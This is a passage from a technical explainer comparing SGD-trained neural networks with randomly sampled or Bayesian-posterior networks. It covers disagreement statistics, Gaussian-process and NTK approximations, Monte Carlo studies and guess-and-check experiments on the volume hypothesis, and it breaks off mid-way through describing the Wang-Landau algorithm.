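In one of their experiments, they trained residual networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. When the runs differed only in their starting weights, the average error was 33.7% and the average disagreement was 30.7%. If errors were independent and equally likely on every image, the runs would disagree on at least 44.7% of images. Disagreement rose to 34.8% when the networks also had separate training images, so training on the same data made them somewhat more alike, but by less than one might expect.

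In a two-class task, if each network had the same 2% chance of misclassifying every example, two networks would disagree on 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or 3.9%, of examples. For disagreement to equal the 2% error rate, the networks have to share more mistakes. On 10,000 examples, each would make 200 mistakes, and they would disagree on 200 examples only if they shared 100 of those mistakes. An example that one network gets wrong would then have a 50% chance of being misclassified by another run. If mistakes were spread evenly, that chance would be 2%, and the networks would share only about four mistakes.

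Error and disagreement are both 2% overall, but Jiang and colleagues point out that on many examples the runs disagree more often than they err, and on many others they err more often than they disagree. This does not fit the simple explanation that 96% of the examples are so easy that every network gets them right, while the other 4% are coin flips. That explanation gives the right totals, but it would make error and disagreement equal on every example.

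They explain the balance through calibration. A method is calibrated, in their sense, if the share of its runs that choose a label matches how often that label is right. If a method is calibrated, then of all the examples that 90% of its runs label "cat" and 10% label "dog", 90% are cats and 10% are dogs. Two runs disagree on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of these examples. The error rate is 10% on the cats and 90% on the dogs, for an average of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. Disagreement is higher than error on the cats and much lower on the dogs, and the differences cancel in the average.

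The same argument predicts how much accuracy varies between runs. With two classes and independent mistakes, the variance of the error rate on n test examples equals the disagreement rate divided by 2n. If disagreement equals error, the variance is the error rate divided by 2n, about half what it would be if all examples were equally hard. Jordan derived this formula from calibration and tested it on 511 two-class tasks made by splitting the CIFAR-10 classes in different ways. It predicted the spread with an R² of 0.996, so errors were concentrated on hard examples to about the same degree in hundreds of tasks.

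However, Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, show that the equality follows almost immediately from the definition of calibration and holds for any calibrated classifier that gives probabilities, not just networks trained with SGD. If random sampling were also calibrated, two randomly sampled networks would disagree about as often as a single one makes a mistake. Kirsch and Gal also found that calibration gets worse on examples where the networks disagree more, and that checking calibration on new data requires the correct labels.

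The equality can also fail badly on a small test set. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment where nearly every network got the same two of the 100 test images wrong, the error was about 2%, but two runs would almost never disagree.

### Comparisons that go beyond these baselines

Restricting the scatter plot to functions with the same number of mistakes removes the effect of accuracy, but Mingard and colleagues do not report correlations within these groups. When mistakes are independent, comparing the one-mistake functions amounts to comparing the methods' error rates on each image. Mingard and colleagues' small plot of these rates provides that comparison, although it uses the NNGP in place of networks with randomly drawn weights.

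We can also compare error rates on individual examples without counting functions. Suppose an SGD-trained network misclassifies example i with probability p_i and a randomly sampled network does so with probability q_i. In a two-class task, the two networks disagree on that example with probability p_i(1 − q_i) + q_i(1 − p_i). Two SGD-trained networks disagree with probability 2p_i(1 − p_i), and two sampled networks with probability 2q_i(1 − q_i). The first rate minus the average of the other two is (p_i − q_i)².

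The extra disagreement between methods therefore measures how far apart their error rates are, averaged over the test set. In the earlier example, two networks from method A disagree on 2.7% of images, while a network from A and one from C disagree on 4.0%. This test needs no correct labels. It also works with thousands of test examples, because it doesn't require any two networks to label every example identically.

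Error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues measure with Cohen's kappa, makes a similar comparison but adjusts for accuracy. Two networks with 2% error would agree on 96.08% of examples if their errors were independent. If they agree on 98%, kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608)/(1 − 0.9608), or 0.49. Under the disagreement equality, two SGD runs have this kappa, so an SGD network and a randomly sampled network with a kappa of 0.49 would be as consistent with each other as two SGD networks are. For methods A and C, kappa is 0.31 between two networks from A and −0.01 between a network from A and one from C.

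Even with identical error rates on every example, the methods could make different combinations of mistakes. For each method, researchers could divide each function's measured probability by the product of its single-example rates, then check whether these ratios correlate between methods. On MNIST, the products already approximate the probabilities of the common functions well, so there may be little left to compare. A task on which mistakes tend to occur together would be more informative.

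Two methods can be equally accurate and still return different functions. Mingard and colleagues also sampled from the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which approximates gradient descent for infinitely wide networks with infinitely small steps. Its average error on MNIST was 1.69%, between those of the NNGP and SGD. But it strongly favoured a single function that made two mistakes. Only 65.8% of SGD runs produced a function that sampling from the NTK also produced, compared with 97.70% for the NNGP in the main experiment. SGD therefore resembled the NNGP more closely than the average errors would suggest.

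Some images may be hard for any accurate method because of the data alone. Comparing one architecture's SGD runs with another architecture's posterior would help to test this. If a convolutional network's SGD runs matched a fully connected network's posterior as well as they matched the convolutional posterior, the agreement would provide little evidence about the architecture's effect. A much better match with the convolutional posterior would mean that the architecture affects which mistakes both methods make.

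Mingard and colleagues report one slightly mismatched comparison. They trained convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST with batch normalisation, which rescales the values passed between layers, and compared them with an NNGP that did not include it. Batch normalisation had a relatively small effect. But it is a minor change to an otherwise unchanged network, so this comparison can't show whether the match would hold after a switch from a convolutional network to a fully connected one.

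## Whether the Gaussian process stands in for random sampling

The MNIST comparisons compared SGD with the NNGP rather than with randomly sampled networks because almost no random network fits 10,000 training images. The probability that one does, P(S), is a product of 10,000 factors, one per image. Each factor is the probability that a random network that labels all the earlier images correctly also gets the next one right. The NNGP still mislabels 1.61% of test images after conditioning on all 10,000, and it does worse with fewer, so a typical factor is at most about 0.984. Multiplying 10,000 such factors gives roughly 10^-70. By this estimate, guess and check would need at least 10^70 draws on average.

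The evidence is therefore only as good as the NNGP's ability to reproduce what those draws would have returned.

### Why a wide random network becomes a Gaussian process

Take a network with one hidden layer of n units and a single output. Unit j forms a weighted sum of the input x and applies a fixed function φ to it. The output adds up the units' contributions:

f(x) = (1/√n) × Σ v_j φ(w_j · x)

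If the weights are independent and random with mean zero, the n contributions are independent random numbers from the same distribution. By the central limit theorem, their scaled sum approaches a Gaussian as n grows. For the same reason, the outputs on any fixed set of inputs approach a joint Gaussian, which is the defining property of a Gaussian process. Mingard and colleagues credit Radford Neal with proving this for one hidden layer in the 1990s. The argument extends to deeper networks one layer at a time.

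To specify a joint Gaussian with mean zero, we need only the covariance for each pair of inputs, which is called the kernel, K(x, x′). Here it is the average of φ(w · x)φ(w · x′) over random w, multiplied by the variance of the output weights. It measures how strongly random networks' outputs for two inputs vary together, and it depends only on the architecture and the weight distribution. ReLU units pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. With these units, the outputs for two inputs of equal length at an angle θ have correlation (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π. This is 1 for identical inputs, 0.61 at 60 degrees and 0.32 at 90 degrees.

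Conditioning on training data now takes only matrix algebra. Let K_SS hold the kernel for every pair of training images, K_ES for every pair of a test and a training image, and K_EE for every pair of test images. If the training outputs equal the labels y up to Gaussian noise of variance σ², the test outputs are again jointly Gaussian:

mean = K_ES (K_SS + σ²I)^-1 y

covariance = K_EE − K_ES (K_SS + σ²I)^-1 K_SE

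Here I is the identity matrix and K_SE is K_ES with its rows and columns exchanged. The predicted mean is a weighted sum of the training labels. After one large matrix calculation, drawing a million sets of test outputs takes little further computation and doesn't require creating any networks.

### Exact sampling from a slightly different posterior

For squared-error loss, Mingard and colleagues sampled from exactly this distribution, with a small noise variance to imitate the low error that SGD reaches. The distribution is conditioned on training outputs near +1 or −1, not just on their signs.

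For example, suppose there is one training image, labeled +1, and one test image 60 degrees from it, so that the outputs for the two images have a correlation of 0.61.

| Condition on the training output | Probability that the test output is positive |
|---|---|
| Positive, as in the definition of P_B | 0.71 |
| Equal to +1, if random outputs have a standard deviation of 1 | 0.78 |
| Equal to +1, if random outputs have a standard deviation of 3 | 0.60 |

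The scale of the outputs doesn't affect the first row, because tripling every output changes no signs, but it does affect the other two. An output of +1 is fairly large for the narrower distribution but close to zero for the wider one, where it is weaker evidence of the sign of the test output. The squared-error estimate can therefore be more or less confident than P_B, depending on the output scale, which has no effect on P_B.

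This difference could create agreement with SGD or hide it. SGD with squared-error loss pushes the training outputs towards +1 and −1, which are also the estimate's targets but not P_B's. But SGD stops at the first pass without training errors, when its outputs may still be far from those targets. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure treats training and test labels differently and so may not be fully Bayesian, but they expect the effect to be small.

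### The right condition with approximate probabilities

The second estimate uses the 0-1 likelihood, the all-or-nothing condition from the definition of P_B. P(S) is now the probability that 10,000 correlated Gaussian numbers all have the right signs, and no practical formula gives it exactly.

Expectation propagation replaces each sign condition with a Gaussian-shaped factor. It adjusts one factor at a time so that the mean and variance of the corresponding output match what the real sign condition would produce given the other factors, and repeats until the factors stop changing. This gives an approximate P(S). A second calculation adds the test images, with the labels that f gives them, to obtain P(f). Dividing P(f) by P(S) gives P_B(f|S).

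P(S) and P(f) are both tiny, so small relative errors in their logarithms can change P_B(f|S) a lot. Suppose P(S) is 10^-100 and P(f) is 10^-102, which makes P_B(f|S) 1%. If the calculation got the exponent of P(f) wrong by 1% and the exponent of P(S) right, P_B(f|S) would be off by a factor of about ten. Errors that change both probabilities by the same factor cancel out.

Mingard and colleagues report that expectation propagation underestimates probabilities, with an error that roughly follows a power law. On logarithmic axes, such an error keeps the points near a straight line but gives the line the wrong slope. They attribute the error to the approximation rather than the choice of loss, because SGD's probabilities under the two losses scattered around the line of equality.

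The constant applied to the estimates forces the totals to match, so agreement in overall level is not evidence that the methods agree. The constant does not correct the slope, so two matching distributions can still look different. The order of the functions is more trustworthy because a power-law error does not change it.

The team could test both estimates on the small Boolean network, for which it had real random draws. For the simplest target functions, expectation propagation gave probabilities close to those from the real draws. For more complex targets, it greatly underestimated the probabilities, and for the most complex ones, sampling from the approximation never returned the same function twice. The squared-error estimate correlated reasonably well with the real draws.

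This is a good reason to give more weight to the squared-error results, including the main MNIST result. But the Boolean network was tiny, and the paper does not establish how large the error from expectation propagation is in realistic systems.

### The neural tangent kernel

The NNGP describes untrained networks, conditioned on data, whereas the neural tangent kernel (NTK) describes trained ones. The kernel, Θ, measures how much a step that raises the output on one input also raises it on another. In the infinite-width limit Θ stays constant during training, so the final outputs have a formula. If a network starts with outputs f₀ and trains to convergence with squared-error loss, its output on a test input x becomes

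f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ_xS Θ_SS^-1 (y − f₀(S))

The starting outputs are Gaussian, so the final outputs are too. But Θ generally differs from K, so the distribution of final outputs is not the NNGP posterior. In the two-image example, with a standard deviation of 1 and one hidden layer, the NTK gives a positive test output with probability 0.72, compared with 0.78 for the NNGP under the same loss.

Mingard and colleagues drew ten million functions from each of these two distributions for the MNIST task and compared them with a million SGD runs. Every function in the NTK sample also appeared in the other two samples, but these functions carried only 77.5% of the NNGP's probability and 65.8% of SGD's. The NTK sample lacked many functions that the other two methods returned fairly often, partly because the NTK gave so much probability to a single function. Mingard and colleagues call this surprising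 and suggest that the NTK's infinitely small training steps may be responsible.

The NTK matched SGD less well than the NNGP did, even though only the NTK includes gradient descent. If infinite-width theory described these training runs accurately, the NTK should have matched better. The NTK formula therefore failed to describe a network with 1,024 units per layer, and because the NNGP formula also assumes infinite width, its success needs checking against finite networks.

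### Whether the limit covers a finite network

The central limit argument applies to a fixed number of inputs as the width grows. The MNIST experiment had 10,000 training images and 1,024 units in the last hidden layer. Once the hidden weights are fixed, the output is a weighted sum of 1,024 unit values, so only about 1,024 of the 10,000 training outputs can vary independently. An infinitely wide network can match all 10,000 by changing its output weights alone, but this one also needs suitable hidden weights. Conditioning on the training set therefore favours some hidden weights over others, an effect the NNGP leaves out.

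Another reason for caution is that randomly sampled networks very rarely fit the training data. The central limit theorem shows that typical outputs look Gaussian, but it does not guarantee that a Gaussian gives the right probability for an event with a probability of 10^-70, or the right probabilities for other outcomes given that event.

Mingard and colleagues support the approximation by citing earlier findings that NNGPs accurately reproduce P(f) for finite networks, but those findings concern the distribution before conditioning. Gaussian processes have also worked well in studies of larger image networks, such as ResNet50 and DenseNet121. This shows that the method is useful beyond small networks, but not that a randomly drawn ResNet50 that fitted the same data would make the same predictions. Pakman and colleagues count infinite width among the strong assumptions behind the 2020 result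 and object that such approximations "do not directly apply to finite, practical networks".

A finite network's posterior can also be non-Gaussian. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (Fisher and Marzouk, 2025) restricts the inner-layer weights to a discrete set of values, which makes the posterior distribution of the predictions exactly a mixture of Gaussians. In some settings, this mixture has separate peaks, unlike a single Gaussian, because weights that fit the training data about equally well give different predictions.

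If a Gaussian approximation gets the shape of a network's posterior wrong, it can also get a classifier's label probabilities wrong. Suppose a finite network's posterior puts 95% probability on a test output very close to +1 and 5% on one very close to −1. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance would put only about 2% on negative outputs, underestimating the chance of a negative label by more than half.

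These objections do not affect the finding that networks can generalise well without gradient descent, at least at infinite width. The stronger claim, that SGD samples from the posterior of the network it trains, needs evidence about that finite network.

### Monte Carlo samples from finite networks

Monte Carlo methods can sample a finite network's posterior without having to draw random weights repeatedly until a set fits the training data. They move through weight space in random steps, designed so that in the long run the time spent in each region is proportional to its posterior probability. The main difficulty is running them for long enough.

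In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020), Wenzel, Roth and colleagues used Langevin dynamics, which combines gradient steps with a carefully chosen amount of random noise. They estimated each gradient from a small batch of examples. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which simulates a particle sliding over the posterior and accepts or rejects each proposed move to correct for errors in the simulation. They calculated every gradient from the whole training set, using 512 specialised processors. Their CIFAR-10 run took more computation than 60 million passes of ordinary SGD.

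| CIFAR-10 experiment | Wenzel and colleagues | Izmailov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-20 | ResNet-20 with a different normalisation |
| Training images | 50,000, randomly flipped and shifted | 40,960, unaltered |
| Variance of the weight distribution | 1 | 1/5 |
| Networks sampled | 27 | 720, from three separate runs |
| Average of the samples | Less accurate than one SGD network | More accurate than an average of 50 SGD networks |

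Both teams sampled weights with a probability density proportional to exp(−U/T), where U is the sum of the cross-entropy losses on all the training examples plus a penalty from the weight distribution. Setting the temperature T to 1 gives the standard posterior, which is the one in the last row of the table. This distribution differs from P_B because it makes weights that misclassify a training example less probable but doesn't exclude them.

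Wenzel and colleagues compared their samples with an SGD network that reached 92.22% accuracy. A low temperature counts the evidence from each example many times over. Lowering it below 1/10 significantly improved the samples' predictions, and at T = 10^-4 their average beat the single SGD network. They called this the cold posterior effect. They found no fault in their sampler that could explain the effect, and on small synthetic problems the sampler agreed closely with HMC. They suspected the weight distribution instead, since a typical random ResNet-20 drawn from it put nearly all images into the same few classes.

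Izmailov and colleagues reran the earlier code and found that the effect disappeared when they turned off data augmentation, the random flips and shifts. Augmentation can't be the whole explanation, because Wenzel and colleagues also found the effect on film reviews, using a text network whose likelihood, they say, was already free of such complications. With the same kind of text network, Izmailov and colleagues got the best accuracy at T = 1. They used a weight distribution with a variance of 1/40 instead of 1 and a different sampler, and either change could explain the different result.

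Both studies' accuracy figures come from averaging the predictions of many sampled networks, which cancels some of the individual networks' mistakes, so it is fairer to compare them with a deep ensemble of SGD networks than with a single one. Izmailov and colleagues found that the ensemble's predicted probabilities were about as close to HMC's as those from standard stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a method that is meant to sample the posterior with less computation than HMC. Repeated SGD training therefore approximated the posterior about as well as a common sampler, though neither reproduced it.

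Larger differences appeared on corrupted images. When Izmailov and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 networks on photographs with 16 kinds of corruption, HMC did worst of the five methods they compared. When the corruption was severe, a single SGD network was more accurate than the average of the HMC samples, although the HMC average was more accurate on clean images. So the two methods tend to produce networks that behave differently away from the training distribution. A test set of 100 ordinary images could not show this difference.

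HMC may not have fully explored the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues checked whether separate runs agreed, using a standard statistic that is close to 1 when they do. It was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on the film reviews. The statistic was much larger for some individual weights, so the runs were sampling different regions of weight space. The predictions are more reliable than the weights, but some of the difference from SGD could come from incomplete sampling.

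*Almost Bayesian* (2025) compares SGD with SGLD, which draws approximate posterior samples. It groups the solutions from both methods into clusters and measures how much of each method's probability falls in each cluster. SGD by itself favoured one cluster. After tempering, which adjusts how sharply SGD's distribution concentrates, its cluster probabilities agreed almost entirely with those of SGLD. This supports a close relationship between the two distributions, but not equality. Because the paper compares clusters rather than labels on individual test examples, it does not show whether the networks make the same mistakes.

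*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the claim that training draws weights from the Bayesian posterior "likely false for real-world neural networks". One reason is that the mixing time, which is how long a random process takes to stop depending on where it started, may be far longer than any training run. Another is that even after mixing, SGD's distribution over weights differs from the posterior at small scales. Trained and randomly sampled networks could still make similar predictions, because many different settings of the weights produce the same function.

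The HMC samples could help test this directly. Izmailov and colleagues planned to make them public, and 720 networks are enough to roughly estimate the error rate on each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Researchers could train several hundred SGD networks on the same 40,960 images and measure the extra disagreement between the two methods.

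## Drawing real networks at random until one fits

Guess and check draws complete networks at random until one fits the training set. Each network it keeps is an exact, independent draw from the posterior of a finite network, so the method needs neither the infinite-width approximation nor a Monte Carlo run of uncertain length. However, the training set has to be tiny.

### Why the method stops at a few dozen examples

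Guess and check needs 1/q draws on average, where q is P(S). About one search in twenty takes more than three times that many.

Suppose first that random networks were equally likely to produce every labelling of the training examples. With n examples and two classes, q would be 2^-n. The last column of this table assumes a computer that tests 100,000 networks per second.

| Training examples | Expected draws with coin-toss labels | Time to find one network |
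|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65,536 | under a second |
| 24 | 17 million | 3 minutes |
| 32 | 4.3 billion | 12 hours |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 127 days |
| 128 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 10^26 years |

At 32 examples, q is about 2 in 10 billion. An experiment needs many networks, and collecting 100 of them would take 50 days at this speed. Each additional example would double the time. With ten classes, each would multiply the time by ten, which is why these studies use two classes.

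Real random networks are more likely to compute simple functions, and this simplicity bias can make q much larger than 2^-n. The probability q is a product with one factor per training example. Each factor, averaged over possible next examples, is the test accuracy of guess and check with the earlier examples as its training set. If guess and check is 83% accurate after 16 examples, the 17th multiplies the expected number of draws by about 1.2 instead of 2. If the factors averaged 0.8, fitting 32 examples would take about 1,300 draws instead of 4.3 billion.

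So the better random networks generalise, the fewer draws it takes to find one that fits the training data. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) ran most of their experiments with at most 32 examples, but they also found networks that fit 128 examples on one easy task, telling handwritten zeros from sevens. Even with 10 billion draws per network, that is feasible only if the factors average at least 0.84. Their success with 128 examples is therefore evidence of simplicity bias, even without test results.

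The bias can also lower q. The simplest function gives every image the same label, so it cannot fit a training set that contains both classes. Suppose 90% of random networks gave every image the same label and the rest labelled images by coin toss. For two examples from opposite classes, q would be 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, a tenth of the coin-toss value. Peleg and Hein note that, for this reason, random networks can do worse than coin tosses on very small training sets.

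### The volume hypothesis

The idea that volume might explain generalisation came before the guess-and-check experiments. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020) trained one image network with 11 gradient-based methods and two that use no gradients. Whichever method they used, the network generalised far better than a linear model. They concluded that the geometry of the loss function, rather than the choice of optimiser alone, explained much of this.

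In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) turned the idea into a hypothesis that guess and check could test. They proposed that the implicit bias of neural networks "may arise from the volume disparity of different ..." (quoted in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*). A basin is a region of weight space where the training loss is low. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) give some theoretical support by proving that randomly drawn interpolating networks generalise when a much smaller network can explain the data.

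The main experiments used LeNet, a small image network with two convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. According to Chiang's slides for a talk on the paper, it had more than 10,000 weights, and the researchers drew each one uniformly between −1 and 1. The tasks were pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with between 2 and 32 training examples. LeNet could fit these training sets perfectly while misclassifying 10,000 test examples, so bad solutions existed. Guess and check could avoid them only if they were rare.

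Chiang and colleagues report that guess and check reached a test accuracy comparable to SGD's, and on MNIST it did much better than linear models. Test accuracy also kept improving as training loss fell, even among networks that already labelled every training example correctly.

For larger training sets and more classes, they replaced guess and check with two other searches that use no gradients. Pattern search changes one weight at a time, and random greedy search tries random points near the best solution so far. Both generalised about as well as SGD. But these searches start from a point in weight space and move only when they find an improvement, so they can have biases of their own, like the learner in the angle example that turned to the nearer edge. The researchers acknowledge in the slides that these experiments do not directly support the volume hypothesis, but the results do show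 that generalisation doesn't depend on following gradients.

### How the starting weights change the result

Peleg and Hein repeated the LeNet comparison with 16 training images of zeros and sevens and the full test set of 2,008. They collected 2,000 networks from each method. When they drew the weights between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy and guess and check averaged 82.8%. This reproduced the similarity, but they then showed that it depended on the weights SGD started from.

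Most practitioners use Kaiming initialisation, which makes the starting weights smaller in layers where each unit has more inputs. With starting weights scaled this way, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%, while guess and check's stayed about the same. SGD now averaged about 74 mistakes on the test set, compared with about 345 for guess and check.

The scale of the weights barely affects guess and check because each label depends only on which output is larger. In a network with ReLU units, if we ignore the constant that each unit adds, doubling all the weights in one layer doubles the network's outputs and leaves every label unchanged. Uniform distributions that differ only in the scale of each layer therefore give exactly the same P_B.

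The scale of the initial weights matters a great deal for SGD. Kaiming initialisation, in its usual form, gives the weights of a unit with n inputs a variance of 2/n, whereas drawing them uniformly between −1 and 1 gives a variance of 1/3. Over LeNet's five layers, this makes the outputs roughly 1,000 times larger. Cross-entropy loss hardly penalises a correct prediction when the outputs are that large. If the correct output exceeds the other by 1, the gradient of the loss with respect to the difference has a size of 0.27, compared with about 1 for a badly wrong prediction. If the correct output exceeds the other by 20, the size is only 0.000000002. So once SGD has corrected the last training error, it has almost no gradient left to follow.

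Peleg and Hein confirmed this by tracking the size of the gradient, which collapsed early in training when the starting weights were large. They argue that Chiang and colleagues had in effect compared random sampling with SGD that stopped too soon. SGD from large starting weights resembles the angle learner, which moved only as far as necessary. A network that has barely moved from its random start could easily be about as accurate as a random network that fits.

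In a further experiment, Peleg and Hein started SGD from 500 networks that guess and check had already found, so it did not have to search for a fit. These networks made no training errors and had an average test accuracy of 82.5%. Almost all of them improved with SGD, and the average rose to 95%. SGD therefore moved from typical points in the fitting region to a smaller part of it with better accuracy, rather than just landing in the largest part.

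Under Mingard and colleagues' usual stopping rule, training would have stopped almost immediately for these 500 networks, leaving them close to where they began. Overtraining improved accuracy by at most half a percentage point in their MNIST experiments, so longer training seems to matter much more with 16 examples than with 10,000.

The random networks still got 83% of the test images right, using 16 training images and no optimiser, compared with 50% for random guessing. The architecture accounts for that 33-point improvement, and well-initialised SGD adds another 13.5 points. These results support the volume hypothesis as an explanation of why networks generalise at all, but not of why trained networks reach 96%.

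### Comparing only networks with similar loss

The two groups also disagree about which networks to compare. Chiang and colleagues sorted the networks from each method into bins by training loss and compared accuracy within each bin. They first had to normalise the loss, because scaling up the weights of a ReLU network that fits its training data lowers the loss without changing how the network labels any image. For example, if the correct output exceeds the other by 2, the loss is 0.13. Doubling one layer's weights raises the difference to 4 and lowers the loss to 0.02.

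Chiang and colleagues removed this freedom by dividing the outputs by the overall size of the weights in each layer. After normalisation, a low loss means the network separates the training examples by a wide margin relative to its weights. Normalisation alone rejects no networks, but the bins do, because a network now has to fit the training set and also have a margin within a certain range. The definition of P_B requires only that a network fit the training set.

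An invented example shows how much the extra condition can hide. Suppose networks with small margins are 80% accurate and those with large margins are 95% accurate, whichever method produced them.

| Method | Share with small margins | Share with large margins | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 90% | 10% | 81.5% |
| SGD | 10% | 90% | 93.5% |

Within each bin, the methods are equally accurate. Overall, SGD is 12 points better, entirely because it finds large margins more often.

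Chiang acknowledges in slides that SGD would do "much much better" without the bins, because high-loss solutions dominate the networks that guess and check finds. It is reasonable to ask whether SGD has any advantage beyond finding lower losses, and comparing networks within bins answers that. But if SGD's implicit bias is a tendency to find wide margins, holding the margin fixed removes the effect the experiment is meant to detect. The unbinned averages are the right ones for comparing P_SGD with P_B.

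Peleg and Hein also trained networks with SGD for one pass through the data, starting from Kaiming weights. These networks had normalised losses much like those of guess and check, but they were more accurate, both on average and at the same loss. Wider margins therefore do not seem to explain all of SGD's advantage, at least as measured by these losses.

### Wider networks

Chiang's slides report that guess and check gets better as LeNet gets wider, which would mean that extra width increases the volume of good solutions. Peleg and Hein object that the normalisation produces this trend.

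They object that Chiang and colleagues measured the size of a layer by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The margin depends on how much a layer can stretch its input, which the Frobenius norm can overstate, and by more in wider layers. For example, a layer that simply copies its input has a true stretch factor of 1 at any width, but its Frobenius norm is 4.5 with 20 units and 11 with 120. Normalisation would divide the wider network's outputs by a larger number and assign it a higher loss, although the two layers do the same thing. To fall into the same bin, the wider network would need a larger real margin, and networks with larger margins tend to be more accurate.

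Peleg and Hein instead divided the outputs by the steepest rate at which they change with the input, measured at the training and test images. This approximates how far an image is from the boundary between the two classes. Within a fixed range of the resulting loss, guess and check became less accurate as the networks got wider. Both analyses used the same networks and differed only in how they normalised the outputs. Peleg and Hein therefore based their main conclusions on average accuracy without loss bins, which normalisation cannot affect.

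For these tests they varied the width of LeNet, from 269 weights up to the full network's 43,746 on MNIST. They also tested a fully connected network and a small residual network. The tasks included telling zeros from sevens and birds from ships, with up to 32 training examples from MNIST and up to 24 from CIFAR-10. For each method and training-set size, they collected 100 networks that fit the training data, and they repeated this with four training subsets.

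SGD generalised better as the networks became wider, on every architecture. Guess and check stayed about the same, apart from a slight improvement for the narrowest LeNets on CIFAR-10. The exact figures above, 96.3% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check, come from the full-width LeNet, where SGD's advantage was large. The probability of drawing a network that fits was also nearly constant across widths. The pattern held at 128 examples for zeros and sevens.

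Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD, since the random networks did not improve with width. The margins of the SGD-trained networks grew strongly with width, while those of the random networks grew only slightly. SGD found a good solution in the narrowest network when it had 400 training examples, so one existed there. With only a few examples, SGD needed the wider network to find one.

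The average accuracy of randomly sampled networks hardly changed between 269 weights and 43,746, so it may not change much in the infinite-width limit that the NNGP describes. This is mildly reassuring about the NNGP, though these training sets are hundreds of times smaller than the ones in the NNGP experiments. The results are less reassuring for the claim that training resembles random sampling, because the accuracy gap between SGD and random sampling grew with width.

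### Deeper networks

To vary depth, Peleg and Hein started with a LeNet of one-third width and repeatedly removed its largest layer. This reduced the number of layers from five to two and, on MNIST, the number of weights from 4,753 to 198.

Random sampling always generalised worse in the deeper networks. SGD also generalised worse with depth on the harder tasks, such as threes against fives and the CIFAR-10 pairs, but did about equally well at every depth on zeros against sevens. Margins shrank with depth under both methods. Deeper networks were also less likely to fit the training set by chance, which Peleg and Hein take as a sign that they produce more complex functions. Because both methods respond similarly to depth, they attribute the decline in generalisation to the architecture, though SGD seems to have compensated for it on zeros against sevens.

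Removing layers also removes weights, so depth and size change together. Size alone probably doesn't explain the results for the random networks, because changing the width altered the number of weights far more and barely affected them. The small training sets are a more serious limit. Peleg and Hein point out that deeper networks do very well when data is plentiful, and they do not claim that depth is harmful in general. They suspect that the same is true of random sampling, but testing this with guess and check would take too much computation.

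The direction of the effect may also depend on the type of model. Alexander and colleagues prove the opposite for matrix factorisation, where guess and check improves with depth and worsens with width. Pakman and colleagues call the recent experiments on the volume hypothesis seemingly contradictory.

### What average accuracy can say about the correlation

Peleg and Hein mainly measured average test accuracy, and Chiang and colleagues also state their result in terms of test accuracy. Test accuracy doesn't show which images the networks got wrong, so neither result directly tests whether P_SGD and P_B correlate across functions.

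The nearly equal accuracies from large starting weights therefore show little about whether the networks make the same predictions. A network with 83.6% accuracy and one with 82.8% could agree on anywhere from 66% to 99% of the test images.

Unequal accuracy is more informative because it sets a minimum on how much the methods differ. With well-scaled starting weights, a typical SGD network and a typical random one must disagree on at least 13.5% of the test images (about 271). The extra disagreement between methods, as defined earlier, must be at least 0.135², or 1.8 percentage points. P_SGD and P_B therefore cannot be equal in this setting, though they could still be strongly correlated on logarithmic axes.

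The scale of the starting weights raises a separate problem for any general claim that SGD samples from the posterior. Changing this scale did not affect P_B but raised SGD's average accuracy from 83.6% to 96.3%, so at most one of those two versions of SGD can match P_B. Practitioners avoid the version that came close to P_B in accuracy.

The gap may narrow as the training set grows. With 16 examples, the random networks made 4.6 times as many mistakes as well-initialised SGD. With the much larger MNIST training sets used by Mingard and colleagues, the NNGP made at most about twice as many mistakes as any SGD variant, and fewer than some. The tasks, networks and optimisers also differed, so these results only suggest a trend.

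Researchers could use guess and check to compare predictions directly, by measuring how often sampled and trained networks misclassify each test image. With 2,000 networks of each kind, the standard error of each rate would be at most about 1.1 percentage points. Peleg and Hein generated that many for their main comparison, all fitted to the same 16 images, so the only other data needed are the labels each network gave the test images.

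## Estimating volumes in weight space

Guess and check finds a fitting network only by luck, so it fails beyond a few dozen training examples. Physicists have the same difficulty with rare states of matter, and they have developed ways to measure how common such states are without waiting for them to occur. Two research groups have used these methods to study how accurate a typical fitting network is when the training set has hundreds of examples. They reached opposite conclusions about whether it is more or less accurate than a trained one.

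### Counting networks by accuracy

Pakman and colleagues studied networks in which every weight is either −1 or +1. A network with N such weights has exactly 2^N possible settings, so its volumes can be expressed as counts. They define g(A,Q) as the number of weight settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q, a quantity that physicists call a density of states. If A and Q are numbers of correct labels and the training set has D examples, the fitting networks are those with A = D. The probability that random sampling returns a network with test accuracy Q is then

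g(D,Q) / Σ g(D,Q′)

where the sum runs over every possible test accuracy Q′. This adds together the posterior probabilities of all functions that get the same number of test images right, so it measures accuracy alone.

The smallest network in the study has 75,958 weights, which can be set in about 10^22,866 ways, too many to check individually. The Wang-Landau algorithm, published in 2001, instead estimates g from a random walk through the settings.

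### The Wang-Landau algorithm

The algorithm divides the possible pairs of A and Q into cells. It starts with the same estimate of g for every cell and a factor f of about 2.718, and then repeats these steps:

1. Propose a change by flipping a few randomly chosen weights, and calculate the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
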